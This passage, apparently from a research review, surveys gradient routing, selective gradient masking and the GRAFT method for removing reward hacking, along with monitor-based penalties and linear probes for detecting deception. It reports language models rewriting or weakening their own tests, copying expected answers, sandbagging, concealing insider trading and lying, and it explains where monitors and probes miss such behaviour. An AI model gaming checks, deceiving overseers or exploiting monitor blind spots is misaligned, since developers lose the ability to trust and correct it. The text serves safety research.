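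The experiment shows that labels on a small share of episodes can separate two behaviours inside a network, even when the agent's input shows which squares are under oversight. But it gives little reason to think that gradient routing is the only way to get a good agent from those labels, or even a much better way than stopping training in time. The post suggests other methods worth comparing. A developer could train a model on the labelled episodes to predict the true reward, then use that model to score the rest. The developer could also penalise the agent when its actions depend on whether a square is under oversight.

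The post also objects to calling the task scalable oversight. Methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge, help people evaluate work they couldn't evaluate alone. Gradient routing gives the supervisor no such help, and it assumes that some labels are completely reliable. The post would call the task sparse supervision, or semi-supervised reinforcement learning in which the agent knows more than its supervisor. Cloud and colleagues used "scalable oversight" in an older sense, to mean learning effectively from limited supervision. That sense also fits Shlegeris's case of an AI system that takes too many actions to check.

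### Capabilities and dispositions

Cloud and colleagues had already called their setting simplistic and narrow. They were particularly concerned that the method needs the network to keep behaving sensibly after part of it is removed. This was easy in their setting because each of the two experts could navigate the grid alone.

To explain when this might fail, they distinguish a capability from a disposition. A capability is the processing that a behaviour requires, such as working out the shortest path to a square. A disposition is the processing that determines whether the agent uses that capability. Deleting a capability is safe in the sense that developers can retrain what remains, but capabilities are often entangled. A security researcher and a criminal hacker need many of the same skills, so it may be impossible to delete the hacker's skills and keep the researcher's.

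Dispositions may be easier to separate, but deleting one forces other parts of the network to handle situations they never handled in training, where they may behave badly. Retraining the network to fix this might bring the bad disposition back, so developers would have to rely on the network as it is after the deletion, or retrain it only on data with very good labels.

Cloud and Goldman-Wetzler have since made gradient routing part of a broader research programme on selective modularity, which aims to give a network known internal parts for the few properties that matter most to safety and train the rest as usual. They leave open whether the gridworld result generalises. One worry is that networks with such parts will perform too poorly to compete with ordinary ones.

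### Removing knowledge when some labels are missing

Absorption has more support from experiments in which researchers try to keep a language model from knowing about a topic. The obvious method is data filtering, which removes documents about the topic before training. Filtering is hard to beat when every such document is labeled, but if some are not, they stay in the training data and the model learns the topic from them.

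Cloud and colleagues tested this on a model with 28 million parameters, trained on 400,000 simple children's stories. They wanted the model to do badly on stories about trees and forests, which made up 20% of the data. A program identified these stories by keywords. To simulate missing labels, they treated some of these stories as ordinary.

They added 64 new units to each of the first five MLP layers and routed words typical of tree stories to them. They routed "tree" at full strength, "bird" less strongly and common words hardly at all. At full strength, they used a weight of −0.75 for the original units in those layers, which pushed those units away from predicting the word. After training, they deleted the new units and briefly trained the model on 64 ordinary stories to repair the damage.

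Whenever some labels were missing, this procedure raised the loss on tree stories more than filtering did. The advantage remained after both models were retrained on 64 tree stories to test how easily the knowledge would return. With complete labels, filtering was the most resistant to retraining.

Another comparison supports the proposed explanation of absorption. Cloud and colleagues trained a model with two experts, one for labelled tree stories and one for everything else, and only one was active at a time. Deleting the tree expert helped remove what the model had learned about trees only when every tree story had a label. The tree expert was switched off during unlabelled tree stories, so it could not reduce the error on them, and the other expert learned about trees too.

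Gradient routing also made the model worse at ordinary stories, and the harm grew with the number of stories routed. For example, one routed model's story about a kind girl contains the sentence "They looked man looked away from a big, searching for a toy." Some of the extra loss on tree stories may therefore reflect general damage. The negative weights could also have contributed, by suppressing the routed words without removing any knowledge. Cloud and colleagues found preliminary evidence against this explanation. Compared with a model trained on perfectly filtered data, the routed model did better on the routed words in tree stories and worse on the other words.

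They also tried the method on virology with a model of 700 million parameters, routing only 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "RNA". Deleting the chosen units at first raised the loss on ordinary text even more than on virology papers. Further training repaired most of the damage, leaving the loss 0.18 above its original level on virology and 0.03 above it on ordinary text. A reader pointed out that the test was uneven because the repair had used thousands of ordinary passages but only two virology papers. The researchers agreed and retrained the model on its normal mixture of training text, which included virology. The loss on ordinary text then almost returned to its original level, while the loss on virology stayed about 0.1 above its own, a smaller effect than the first test had shown.

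### Noisy labels at larger scale

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed **selective gradient masking**, a version that does less harm to the rest of the model. They reserve some attention heads and MLP units in every layer for the unwanted topic and sort the training data into three groups.

- Text confidently labelled as unwanted changes only the reserved parameters.
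- Text confidently labelled as acceptable trains the model with the reserved parameters set to zero, so that the rest learns to work without them.
- Text with an uncertain label, or none, trains the whole model normally.

After training, the method permanently sets the reserved parameters to zero. It blocks changes to parameters directly, whereas the original method blocked the signal passing through activations, which also altered what earlier layers learned.

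In their controlled test, they trained a model with 64 million parameters on stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove its ability in Spanish, leaving varying shares of the Spanish stories unlabelled. When any of these stories were unlabelled, selective gradient masking removed Spanish more thoroughly than either filtering or the original form of gradient routing. The resulting model was also better at English than one trained with the original method, though still worse than one trained with filtering.

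This experiment gives the most direct evidence for absorption so far. Shilov and colleagues measured how strongly each unlabelled story changed the two sets of parameters. Spanish stories mainly changed the reserved ones, although the training rule didn't require this. They also estimated that less Spanish leaked into the rest of the network as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. If that trend continued, the method would work better on large models, but the largest model tested here was slightly smaller than Pythia-70M.

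Leaving labels out at random is an easier test than real use, where a classifier tends to miss the subtle cases. Shilov and colleagues therefore also trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, using an existing content classifier to label articles about biology. They compared their method, selective gradient masking, with a weak filter that removed only the biology articles and a strict one that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. At the same loss on other subjects, selective gradient masking gave a higher loss on biology than either filter. It needed about 6% more computation to reach the same general performance.

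The models were also slow to relearn the removed knowledge. Shilov and colleagues retrained each one on biology until its loss matched that of a model that had learned biology normally.

| How they removed biology | Biology text needed to restore it |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a finished model to scramble its activations on biology | 13 million tokens |
| Weak filter | 85 million tokens |
| Strict filter | 92 million tokens |
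| Selective gradient masking | 92 million tokens |

By this measure, a model trained on the biology articles that then had its reserved parameters removed was no easier to retrain than a model never trained on those articles.

These results concern imperfect labels more than scarce ones, because the classifier labelled all of Wikipedia. But they suggest that a developer with few labels might need to cover only enough of the unwanted material to establish a part of the network where the rest is also learned. Filtering can't use labels this way, since the whole network learns from any unwanted document the filter misses.

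Selective gradient masking has to run during training from scratch, which is expensive. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) adapts it to existing models in which components called routers pick a few of many experts for each token. The method adjusts only the experts and the routers. Training on hazardous text can change only a designated set of experts, while training on general text changes the others, with the designated set unavailable. This is meant to make hazardous knowledge build up in the designated experts and fade from the rest, so that a developer can remove it.

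Other researchers have also used gradient routing in reinforcement learning, with language models that learn to cheat on their tasks. Labels seem to help there too. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* reports that a version without labelled examples suppressed about 63% of the cheating, while versions with them suppressed nearly all of it.

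## Containing reward hacking with a monitor that misses some of it

A language model trained on a reward often finds a way to score well that its developers didn't intend, such as rewriting the tests that check its code. Researchers call this reward hacking. One remedy is to run a monitor (any classifier that flags unwanted behaviour) over the model's answers and reduce the reward for those it flags. But if the monitor consistently misses one kind of hack, that kind then earns more reward than the others, and the model may learn it instead. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu et al., 2026) proposes a form of gradient routing called GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning). As in the gridworld, the labels (here the monitor's flags) are used only to choose which parameters learn from each answer, not to change the reward.

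### Two adapters and an anchor

GRAFT starts from a finished model. The developer freezes it and adds two small sets of new units, the RETAIN adapter and the FORGET adapter, to every MLP layer. Each layer then computes

output = MLP(x) + R(x) + F(x)

where the adapters' outputs R(x) and F(x) are zero at the start. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the two adapters together added about 0.7%. Each training step has four parts:

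1. With both adapters on, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and the environment scores them with its usual, flawed reward.
2. The monitor flags the answers in which it detects a hack.
3. Unflagged answers train both adapters. Flagged answers train only the FORGET adapter, at double strength.
4. With the FORGET adapter off, the model also answers prompts from an "anchor" environment where it can't hack. These answers train only the RETAIN adapter.

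After training, the developer deletes the FORGET adapter. The anchor is included because the other three parts never train the model without that adapter, which is the form people will use.

The doubling keeps the monitor from accidentally acting as a penalty. A flagged answer trains only half of the new parameters, so without the doubling the model would learn flagged hacks more slowly than missed ones. Ward and colleagues also had to change the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. The usual optimizer scales each parameter's changes by the size of its recent gradients, which would have cancelled the effect of both skipping and doubling.

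The researchers also tried LoRA, a common type of adapter that adds a correction to an existing matrix of parameters, but the hacking separated less cleanly. Two LoRA adapters on the same matrix W give W + Δ₁ + Δ₂, where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are their corrections. If these could be any matrices, every unflagged answer would change both in exactly the same way. The researchers think a weaker version of this effect makes real LoRA adapters become similar.

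### Four answers about a banana

The training algorithm, GRPO, compares answers to the same prompt. It gives each answer an advantage, and answers with a positive advantage become more likely. GRAFT calculates it as

advantage = (r − b) / (s + ε)

where r is the answer's reward, b is the average reward of the unflagged answers in the group, s is the standard deviation of all the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Ordinary GRPO averages over the whole group. Flagged answers usually have high rewards, so including them in b would give the answers that train the RETAIN adapter mostly negative advantages.

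In one of the paper's test environments, the model answers simple questions such as "What color is a banana?" It earns 1 point for the right answer and, because of a deliberate flaw, 0.1 for each of the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite". The monitor catches every word except "indeed". For a group made up of the four answers below, b = (1.0 + 1.1) / 2 = 1.05 and s is about 0.42. The last column shows ordinary GRPO with 10 points subtracted from flagged answers, the penalty the researchers chose for this environment.

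| Answer | Reward | Flagged? | GRAFT trains | GRAFT advantage | Advantage with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A banana is yellow. | 1.0 | no | both adapters | −0.12 | +0.99 |
| A banana is actually yellow. | 1.1 | yes | FORGET only | +0.12 | −0.90 |
| A banana is indeed yellow. | 1.1 | no | both adapters | +0.12 | +1.01 |
| A banana is actually green. | 0.1 | yes | FORGET only | −2.26 | −1.09 |

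With the penalty, the model soon stops saying "actually". A later group might contain only plain answers and answers with "indeed", in equal numbers. The plain answers would have an advantage of −1 and the "indeed" answers +1, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies even a difference of 0.1 in reward. The model then learns to say "indeed" every time, as it did in the experiment.

With GRAFT, "actually yellow" and "indeed yellow" have the same advantage, so training doesn't push the model to switch from one to the other. But the "indeed" answer still trains both adapters, and so does the plain answer, which becomes less likely. In this group alone, the RETAIN adapter learns to hack. Success therefore depends on how often missed hacks occur during training and where the model learns them.

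Ward and colleagues suggest three reasons why the RETAIN adapter might learn little from the hacks that the monitor misses. A model that already earns the extra reward with "actually" gains less by trying other hacks, so it may rarely produce one that the monitor misses. The FORGET adapter may also have made all such words likely, in which case an unsurprising answer with "indeed" leads to only a small update. They call this inoculation. Finally, absorption may concentrate the update in the FORGET adapter.

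### An 8-billion-parameter model that can edit its own test

Their main experiment uses an environment from *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026). The model receives some numbers and a target, and has to write an expression that reaches the target using each number once. For example, if the numbers are 44, 19 and 35 and the target is 98, then 44 + 19 + 35 works. The model returns one file containing its solution and another containing the test that checks it, and earns the reward if the solution passes the test it returned.

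The model can cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, by removing the check that each number appears once, or by changing the problem to an easier one. The monitor, a program, catches every replaced test and nothing else.

Ward and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on solutions that Khalifa and colleagues had collected from OpenAI's o4-mini. About 1.2% of these solutions were hacks that o4-mini had produced unprompted. The fine-tuned model hacked in 4.7% of its answers, which made it more likely to discover hacking in every later run. Ward and colleagues then compared GRAFT with several alternatives and measured the "clean solve rate" on a version of the game where hacking is impossible.

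| Method | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | Used the flawed reward alone | Mostly replaced tests; two of three runs collapsed |
| Reward penalty | Subtracted reward from flagged answers | No replaced tests, but removed the number check in about 26% of answers |
| Inoculation prompting | Told the model during training that it should or could hack, then dropped the instruction | Less hacking, but lower clean solve rate than GRAFT |
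| Preventative steering | Added a hacking direction to the activations during training, then removed it | Less hacking, but lower clean solve rate than GRAFT |
| Anchor only | Trained only on separate programming problems | Learned no hacking, but improved only slightly at the game |
| GRAFT without routing | Let every answer train both adapters, then deleted FORGET | Hacked in about 22% of answers; clean solve rate like GRAFT's |
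| GRAFT | Routed flagged answers to FORGET, then deleted it | Almost no hacking; clean solve rate about 16 points above the starting model |

The comparison with GRAFT without routing shows that deleting half of the new parameters is not enough on its own. The monitor's blind spot can also mislead a developer. Among the methods other than GRAFT, a developer who could see only the flawed reward and the flagged hacks would have chosen a penalised model that hacked in 28% of its answers.

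Before the deletion, the GRAFT model replaced the test in up to 38% of its answers. The hacks that the monitor couldn't catch never became common, even with both adapters on. GRAFT succeeded in this experiment mainly because the model settled on a hack the monitor could catch and didn't go on to learn others. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that deleting the FORGET adapter removes hacks the monitor has missed.

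GRAFT's lead also depended on how often the environment rewarded hacking. When the researchers changed half of the prompts so that hacking earned no reward, and told the model so in those prompts, all methods reached roughly the same clean solve rate. Inoculation prompting also matched GRAFT on hacking, without using a monitor during training.

The penalty would have worked better with a better monitor. Every hack in this environment involves changing something the model should have left alone, so a program that compares the files before and after would catch them all. When Khalifa and colleagues penalized every successful hack by a related model, Qwen2.5-7B, hacking fell below 20% and the model kept getting better at the real task. Removing the hacks from the fine-tuning data before reinforcement learning worked even better. Hacking stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78% of the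 problems. GRAFT is therefore mainly of interest where developers can't build a monitor or filter this thorough.

Ward and colleagues also tested the trained models on two other sets of programming problems, adapted so that models could cheat in similar ways. On one set, from the practice site LeetCode, the GRAFT model with both adapters hacked in 39.6% of its answers, compared with 11.5% for the starting model. It mostly copied the expected answers from the visible tests into its code, a hack that was impossible in the number game. Deleting the FORGET adapter reduced the rate to 9.9%. What the model learned from replacing tests had therefore carried over to another form of cheating, and it was contained in the FORGET adapter.

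The penalised model copied expected answers in 29% of cases on these problems. Training on the anchor alone gave the best LeetCode results, which is unsurprising because the anchor consisted of LeetCode problems. The transfer was also fragile. On only one of five further versions, with prompts less like those in training, did the GRAFT model hack noticeably more than the starting model before its adapter was deleted. On the other four, there was no extra hacking to remove, and deleting the adapter lowered performance by 3 to 7 points.

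### Hacks that the monitor never flags

Ward and colleagues studied a setup closer to the banana problem in six small environments, using SmolLM2-135M, which has only 135 million parameters. The tasks included adding numbers, sorting a list and naming the country a city is in. In each environment, hacking earned reward on half of the prompts, which the model could learn to recognise. For example, the extra words in answers about cities earned reward only if the city was in the Americas. The monitor caught some forms of each hack and always missed others.

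Penalising flagged answers and discarding them each removed most of the hacks that the monitor detected, but left high rates of those it missed. GRAFT models hacked less than models trained with any other method, and were better at the tasks than the original model. In some environments, the model with both adapters kept producing hacks that the monitor missed throughout training, but hardly any remained after one adapter was deleted. A lack of exploration can't explain that drop, so inoculation or absorption probably contributed.

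Unlike the basic method, these runs used the monitor in the reward, although for far fewer answers than in ordinary penalty training. SmolLM2 was so weak that the researchers struggled to find a separate anchor environment that was useful but different enough from the original. They instead sampled a fifth of the answers from the original environment with the FORGET adapter off, and penalised those the monitor flagged.

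They also tried an anchor made up of the prompts on which hacking wasn't rewarded, with no penalty. GRAFT still removed all hacking, even with 16 ordinary answers for every anchor answer. Ordinary training with a penalty failed to remove it in five of the six environments, even when half of the answers came from the anchor. But the GRAFT models may have improved at the tasks only because of the anchor prompts, which trained them directly on the tasks.

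Without an anchor, hacking stayed about as low as with one, but task performance fell almost to zero in two environments and below the starting model's in a third. In the number game, the anchor made no significant difference: task performance was 77.8% without it and 79.2% with it, compared with 60.2% for the starting model. The researchers suspect that longer training would make the anchor necessary there too. Needing an anchor is a practical difficulty, because a developer who knew which environments were free of hacks would have less need for GRAFT. The researchers suggest using easier problems as anchors, since people can check those more reliably.

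To test the effect of fewer labels, they had the monitor flag a random 50%, 25% or 10% of the hacks it could recognise. GRAFT led to less hacking than the penalty at every level, and often still cut hacking substantially at 10%, but its task performance was often worse. Even 10% probably meant thousands of labels, because a run involved at least 256,000 answers.

GRAFT clearly failed in the addition task when the researchers swapped the hacks that the monitor caught with those it missed. The model went on to hack about 60% of the time. The same swap did little harm in two other environments, where the monitor could still catch a substantial share of the hacks. A developer whose monitor had a real blind spot wouldn't know which case applied.

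The researchers also made a version of the sorting task in which the model couldn't easily tell when the hack, copying the list without sorting it, would be rewarded. The model came to do this on every prompt, so there were no sorted lists for training to reinforce. GRAFT can't fix this because it leaves the reward unchanged. Penalising flagged hacks did slightly better, since it gave the model a reason to try something else.

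### Learning from transcripts that contain hacks

The largest test involved no reinforcement learning. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) contains 331 computer tasks with automatic checks that a model can fool, along with 3,632 transcripts of hacks and 2,352 of honest attempts by three leading models. Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B to imitate these transcripts, using equal numbers of hacks and honest solutions. They gave the method labels for a random fifth of the hacks, or a tenth of all the training data. This was fewer than 500 transcripts, the smallest set of labels in any of their experiments.

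Transcripts labelled as hacks trained only the FORGET adapter. The rest trained both adapters, except for a random 1% that served as the anchor. Some of the anchor transcripts were hacks, but this does less damage when the model imitates fixed transcripts, because it can't produce more hacks to learn from.

The researchers then tested the model on 99 new tasks, using another language model to judge which attempts were hacks. When prompted to look for ways to fool the checks, the GRAFT model never hacked. The original model and one trained only on honest transcripts each hacked on about 30% of tasks, and GRAFT without routing hacked on about 80%. GRAFT also solved as many tasks correctly as the model trained only on honest transcripts. As the paper notes, a model that won't hack when told to is disobeying its user, so developers wouldn't necessarily want this result. But it suggests that deleting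 the adapter removed a tendency the model had before this training.

Under normal prompts the advantage mostly disappeared. Hacking stayed below about 5% with nearly every method, including GRAFT without routing, which also solved more tasks than full GRAFT. The researchers trained only one model per method, and 99 tasks are too few to reveal small differences.

This experiment also helps distinguish between the possible explanations, because a model that imitates fixed transcripts doesn't explore. In one alternative to GRAFT, the researchers first trained the FORGET adapter on labelled hacks and then froze it, which should provide inoculation but no absorption. GRAFT did better, so inoculation from a fixed adapter can't be the whole explanation. But the direct evidence for absorption is weak. In exploratory runs on the small environments, Ward and colleagues did not find the strong separation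 between the two sets of parameters that Shilov and colleagues had measured with unlabelled Spanish stories.

### How good a penalty can be

The case for GRAFT depends on the assumption that penalties often teach models to exploit a monitor's mistakes. Ward and colleagues selected environments where this happens but didn't measure how common it is elsewhere. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), Wong, Engels and Nanda tested penalties with more realistic monitors. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems where it could overwrite the tests, and penalised answers flagged by another language model or a probe. Most runs still ended in hacking, and models learned to produce hacks that the monitors misjudged.

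Wong and colleagues then simulated monitors that made random mistakes. At 70% and 90% accuracy, these worked at least as well as realistic monitors that had been equally or more accurate before training. Random mistakes are harder to exploit because no form of hack goes undetected every time. With the 90% monitor, a hack earned less reward on average than an honest attempt (about 0.8 versus about 1.25). Labels were also missing at random in some of the GRAFT tests, including the one with Qwen3-32B, so those tests, like Shilov and colleagues' Spanish test, were easier than real use.

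Wong and colleagues also improved the penalties by using a stronger model as the judge, setting it to flag more answers and adding easier problems to the training data. In a task where the model wrote short biographies and earned reward for detail, a simple judge did not reduce invented facts, while the improved one suppressed them completely. In a medical chat task, the improved judge reduced agreement with patients' mistaken diagnoses to the level of a model trained without the flaw in the reward. Nobody has compared GRAFT with penalties this good, or tested it in reinforcement learning with a language model as the monitor. GRAFT and penalties can also work together, for example by penalising what one monitor flags and routing what another flags.

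False alarms are another gap in the evidence, because Ward and colleagues designed their monitors to miss hacks, not to flag honest answers by mistake. An honest answer that the monitor flags trains only the FORGET adapter, so the model may lose what it learned from that answer. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* therefore predicts that routing will tolerate missed hacks better than false alarms, though nobody has tested this. The post also describes an attempt to build a monitor from directions in the model's own activations, computed as the average difference between hacked and honest solutions in about 20 pairs. On a score that gives extra weight to avoiding false alarms, where 1 is perfect, none of these directions got above 0.5, and even a direction fitted to the true labels reached only 0.69.

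## A deception probe fitted on a few examples and tested on others

The monitor that looked for hacked solutions along a direction in the model's activations was a simple probe, and it did badly. Probes for deception have done better, at least on lies like those in their training data. On these, a probe trained on a few hundred examples that take almost no effort to collect can be nearly perfect. On other lies, longer inputs or harder questions, the same probe may still do well, or it may score honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

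### Fitting a probe

The best-known method comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025). According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tell a model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, then insert a simple fact as though the model had written it, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth". They then repeat this with the same fact, but tell the model to pretend to be a deceptive person. Each example's label is the instruction the model received, so nobody has to read or grade anything.

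They then record the activations at one layer for each token of the statement except the last five, because those could reveal whether the statement is literally true. At "The blue whale is the", the model has not yet reached those tokens, and the two versions differ only in the preceding instruction.

Natarajan and colleagues averaged the remaining activations into one vector h per statement and fitted a logistic regression:

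P(deceptive) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Fitting the probe means finding the w and b that give the correct labels the highest probability, with a penalty on large values of w. The training set had about 200 facts.

A small example shows the arithmetic. Suppose that activations had only two numbers, and that two honest statements gave (1, 2) and (2, 1) while two deceptive ones gave (3, 2) and (4, 3). A simpler method than logistic regression is to subtract the honest average, (1.5, 1.5), from the deceptive average, (3.5, 2.5), which gives w = (2, 1). Setting b to −7 puts the point halfway between the averages at zero. The score is then

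w·h + b = 2h₁ + h₂ − 7

which comes to −3 and −2 for the honest statements and +1 and +4 for the deceptive ones.

To use the probe, a developer also needs a threshold above which it raises an alarm. Developers usually choose one by running the probe on honest answers and counting how many each possible threshold would flag. Suppose ten honest answers score −5, −4, −4, −3, −3, −2, −2, −1, 0 and 2, and five deceptive answers score 1, 1, 3, 4 and 6. A developer who accepts one false alarm in ten can flag everything above 0 and catch all five deceptive answers. A developer who accepts none can only flag scores above 2, and catches three. The AUROC is 0.96 in both cases, because the deceptive answer scores higher in 48 of the 50 possible pairs of one honest and one deceptive answer. So a probe with a high AUROC can still have low recall, catching only a small share of the deceptive answers, once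 the developer limits false alarms to 1% or less.

Real activations are much longer. In Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, they have 5,376 numbers per token at each layer. With about 400 training vectors (200 facts under two instructions), many directions would usually separate the two classes perfectly, and the labels don't show which one represents deception.

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different instructions, facts, layers and token positions to find out which choices matter. The wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the set of facts and 0.6% for the token positions. The instructions mattered about as much when the researchers repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B.

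### A strong result and a correction

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their probe on deception much more elaborate than the facts they had trained it on. In some tests the model concealed insider trading, and in others it sandbagged, meaning it deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation. Natarajan and colleagues report that the probe's AUROC was above 0.96 on datasets of this kind. The probe transferred impressively from training labels that required no human judgement.

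Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers with a false-alarm rate of 1%. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. Correcting it lowered recall to 73.2%. The probe's AUROC was unaffected because AUROC does not depend on the choice of threshold.

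It is also unclear how much such a probe adds to a text-only monitor. Parrack and colleagues (2025) compared text monitors with and without these probes. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) describes the advantage of reading activations as modest. Parrack and colleagues also confirmed that the probes often flag harmless fiction and role-play as deceptive.

### Lies of a different kind

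On Gemma 2 9B, the same recipe gave uneven results. Natarajan and colleagues tested it on ten datasets and got an average AUROC of 0.689. The score was 0.984 on a game in which the model was told to convince the user of something false, but only 0.374 on questions from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict what they know. Probes trained on part of each dataset and tested on the rest scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations therefore contained the information needed to detect deception, but the probe trained on simple facts had learned the wrong direction.

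Better instructions helped somewhat. The best single probe, which the researchers chose using a few examples from three of the datasets, had an average AUROC of 0.721. Choosing the best instructions for each dataset after seeing the results raised the average to 0.797. On the MASK questions, for instance, instructions about lying under pressure raised the AUROC to 0.697. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that developers should decide which kind of deception they are worried about and fit a probe for it. This is sensible, but such probes may miss kinds of deception the developers haven't thought of.

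Kretschmar and colleagues found similar problems with *Liars' Bench* (2025), a collection of lies told by open models for different reasons. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) retested four parts of it using Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. The training data included 1,000 examples from another dataset, DolusChat. The table shows the AUROC of a logistic probe about two thirds of the way through the network, next to that of a probe trained on the same kind of lie as the test.

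| What the model lies about | Probe trained on other lies | Probe trained on the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Itself, such as whether it is human | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Multiple-choice answers, in a harmful context | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Whether it knows how to do something dangerous | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The comparison exaggerates the effect of the training data, because the probes in the last column also used activations taken after a follow-up question that asked whether the answer was deceptive. The pattern was different in the early layers, where the AUROC for multiple-choice answers was 0.64 about a fifth of the way through the network, so no single layer was best for every kind of lie.

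An AUROC of 0.13 is much worse than guessing. Reversing the probe's scores would give 0.87, but a developer would need labelled lies of that kind to know to reverse them. *Liars' Bench* reported a similar AUROC of 0.12 for a probe on another model, Llama 3.3 70B. Kumar also found a similar reversal in the largest Gemma 3 model, where a probe trained on false answers to factual questions scored 0.147 on MASK.

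Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the model represents a denial of dangerous knowledge in the opposite way from an ordinary fabrication. A simpler possible explanation is that the probe learned to detect bad behaviour in general. It would then rate the honest answer as more deceptive than the lie, because in this test the honest answer admits to dangerous knowledge and the lie is a harmless-sounding denial. Some of the labels may also be wrong, since Cooney and colleagues found errors in this part of the benchmark.

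In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) tried to find a direction that would transfer better. They fitted a probe to role-play answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It scored 0.706 on reports about insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging. They then reduced the role-play activations to 100 principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. Probes trained on the test data using only these components reached 0.936 and 0.869, so the components contained enough information for a better probe.

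Next, they used labels from the test datasets to choose a small set of components, usually 8 to 15, but still fitted the probe only to role-play examples. The probe scored 0.929 on insider trading and 0.832 on sandbagging, so the test labels were needed only to choose the components. A probe restricted to the components that the original probe relied on most transferred about as badly as before.

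Yoo and Skapars also tried to choose components without any labels from the test datasets. A language model read the role-play examples at the two extremes of each component, described the difference, and rated how well it would apply elsewhere. People do something similar with features in SHIFT. A probe using the 19 highest-rated components scored 0.881 for insider trading, closing 78% of the gap to the best choice of components, and 0.662 for sandbagging, closing only 25%. Yoo and Skapars tested one model and trained on one dataset, so the difference between the two results is hard to interpret.

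### What the probe learned instead

Kumar's experiments show how a probe can score almost perfectly without detecting lies. He told Gemma 3 models to answer factual questions either honestly or falsely, and fitted probes to the activations at the last token of each answer. On new questions, the probes scored at least 0.998 for models of every size. But in 29% to 41% of the cases where the model was told to answer falsely, it gave the correct answer anyway, so it might not have lied. The probe on the largest model separated these cases from honest ones (0.998) almost as well as it separated confirmed lies from honest ones (1.000).

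Kumar notes that the probe might have detected an intention to deceive that the model didn't act on. It might instead have detected only the instruction. In either case, its score didn't depend on whether the model's answer was false.

The probe also did no better than guessing when the largest model wrote in unusual styles, such as pirate speech or Shakespearean language. Adding four of the eight styles to the training data raised the average AUROC on the other four to 0.983. However, the lies in these tests still came from instructions to lie, so the probe could have been detecting the instructions.

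As with the bracket strings, a random sample held back from the training data won't reveal such shortcuts. The useful test examples are those in which deception and the suspected shortcut come apart:

| Test examples | What a wrong score suggests the probe has learned |
|---|---|
| The model has instructions to lie but tells the truth | The instruction |
| Honest fiction or role-play | Invented content |
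| Negated versions of statements from the training data | The wording |
| Familiar answers in a new style | The style |
| The same denial from two models, true for only one | The text, and not what the model knows |

Natarajan and colleagues cite earlier failures on two of these tests. Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) found that probes trained on factual statements misclassified their negations. Levy (2024) found that another set of classifiers mainly distinguished recalling facts from other tasks, such as writing science fiction.

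A probe can also detect a signal that accompanies deception but doesn't cause it. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) tests whether probes transfer between lies a model was told to tell and lies it tells unprompted. It reports a mismatch between detecting deception and controlling it.

### Whether the models were lying

Some of a probe's apparent failures may come from wrong labels in the test set. To label an answer as deceptive, a researcher has to know what the model believes and sometimes what it intends. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers often know neither. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice might be responding by reflex, much as an opossum plays dead without thinking about what its predator believes. A model playing a dishonest character may not intend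 to mislead anyone. A prompt meant to make a model lie may change what it believes, so that its false answer is sincere.

Detecting statements that the model itself believes to be false, whatever its intentions, avoids part of this problem but still requires evidence of belief. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide something and checked that the models' written reasoning showed they knew it. For example, one model was trained to believe that the user is a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. When translating the user's account of a trip to the bakery into French, it reasoned that she was female and chose "allée", the feminine form. When asked directly about the user's gender, it said it had no information.

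The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on lies and on honest answers. Guessing gives 0.5. On lies the original models told when prompted to, the median for each detector was between 0.81 and 0.85. On the specially trained models, the detectors that used activations or the probabilities of follow-up answers fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs.

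### From easy questions to hard ones

Earlier research avoided some of this uncertainty by building the error into the model. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a particular mistake when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, for example, a model should accept 12 + 34 = 46 when the prompt contains "Alice", but with "Bob" it should accept only sums whose first digit is one too high, such as 12 + 34 = 56.

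They trained probes to predict Alice's answers in her own contexts. The model outputs the correct answer there, so a probe could fit the labels equally well by tracking either the correct answer or the model's upcoming output. In Bob's contexts, these two differ. In the most demanding test, they trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's.

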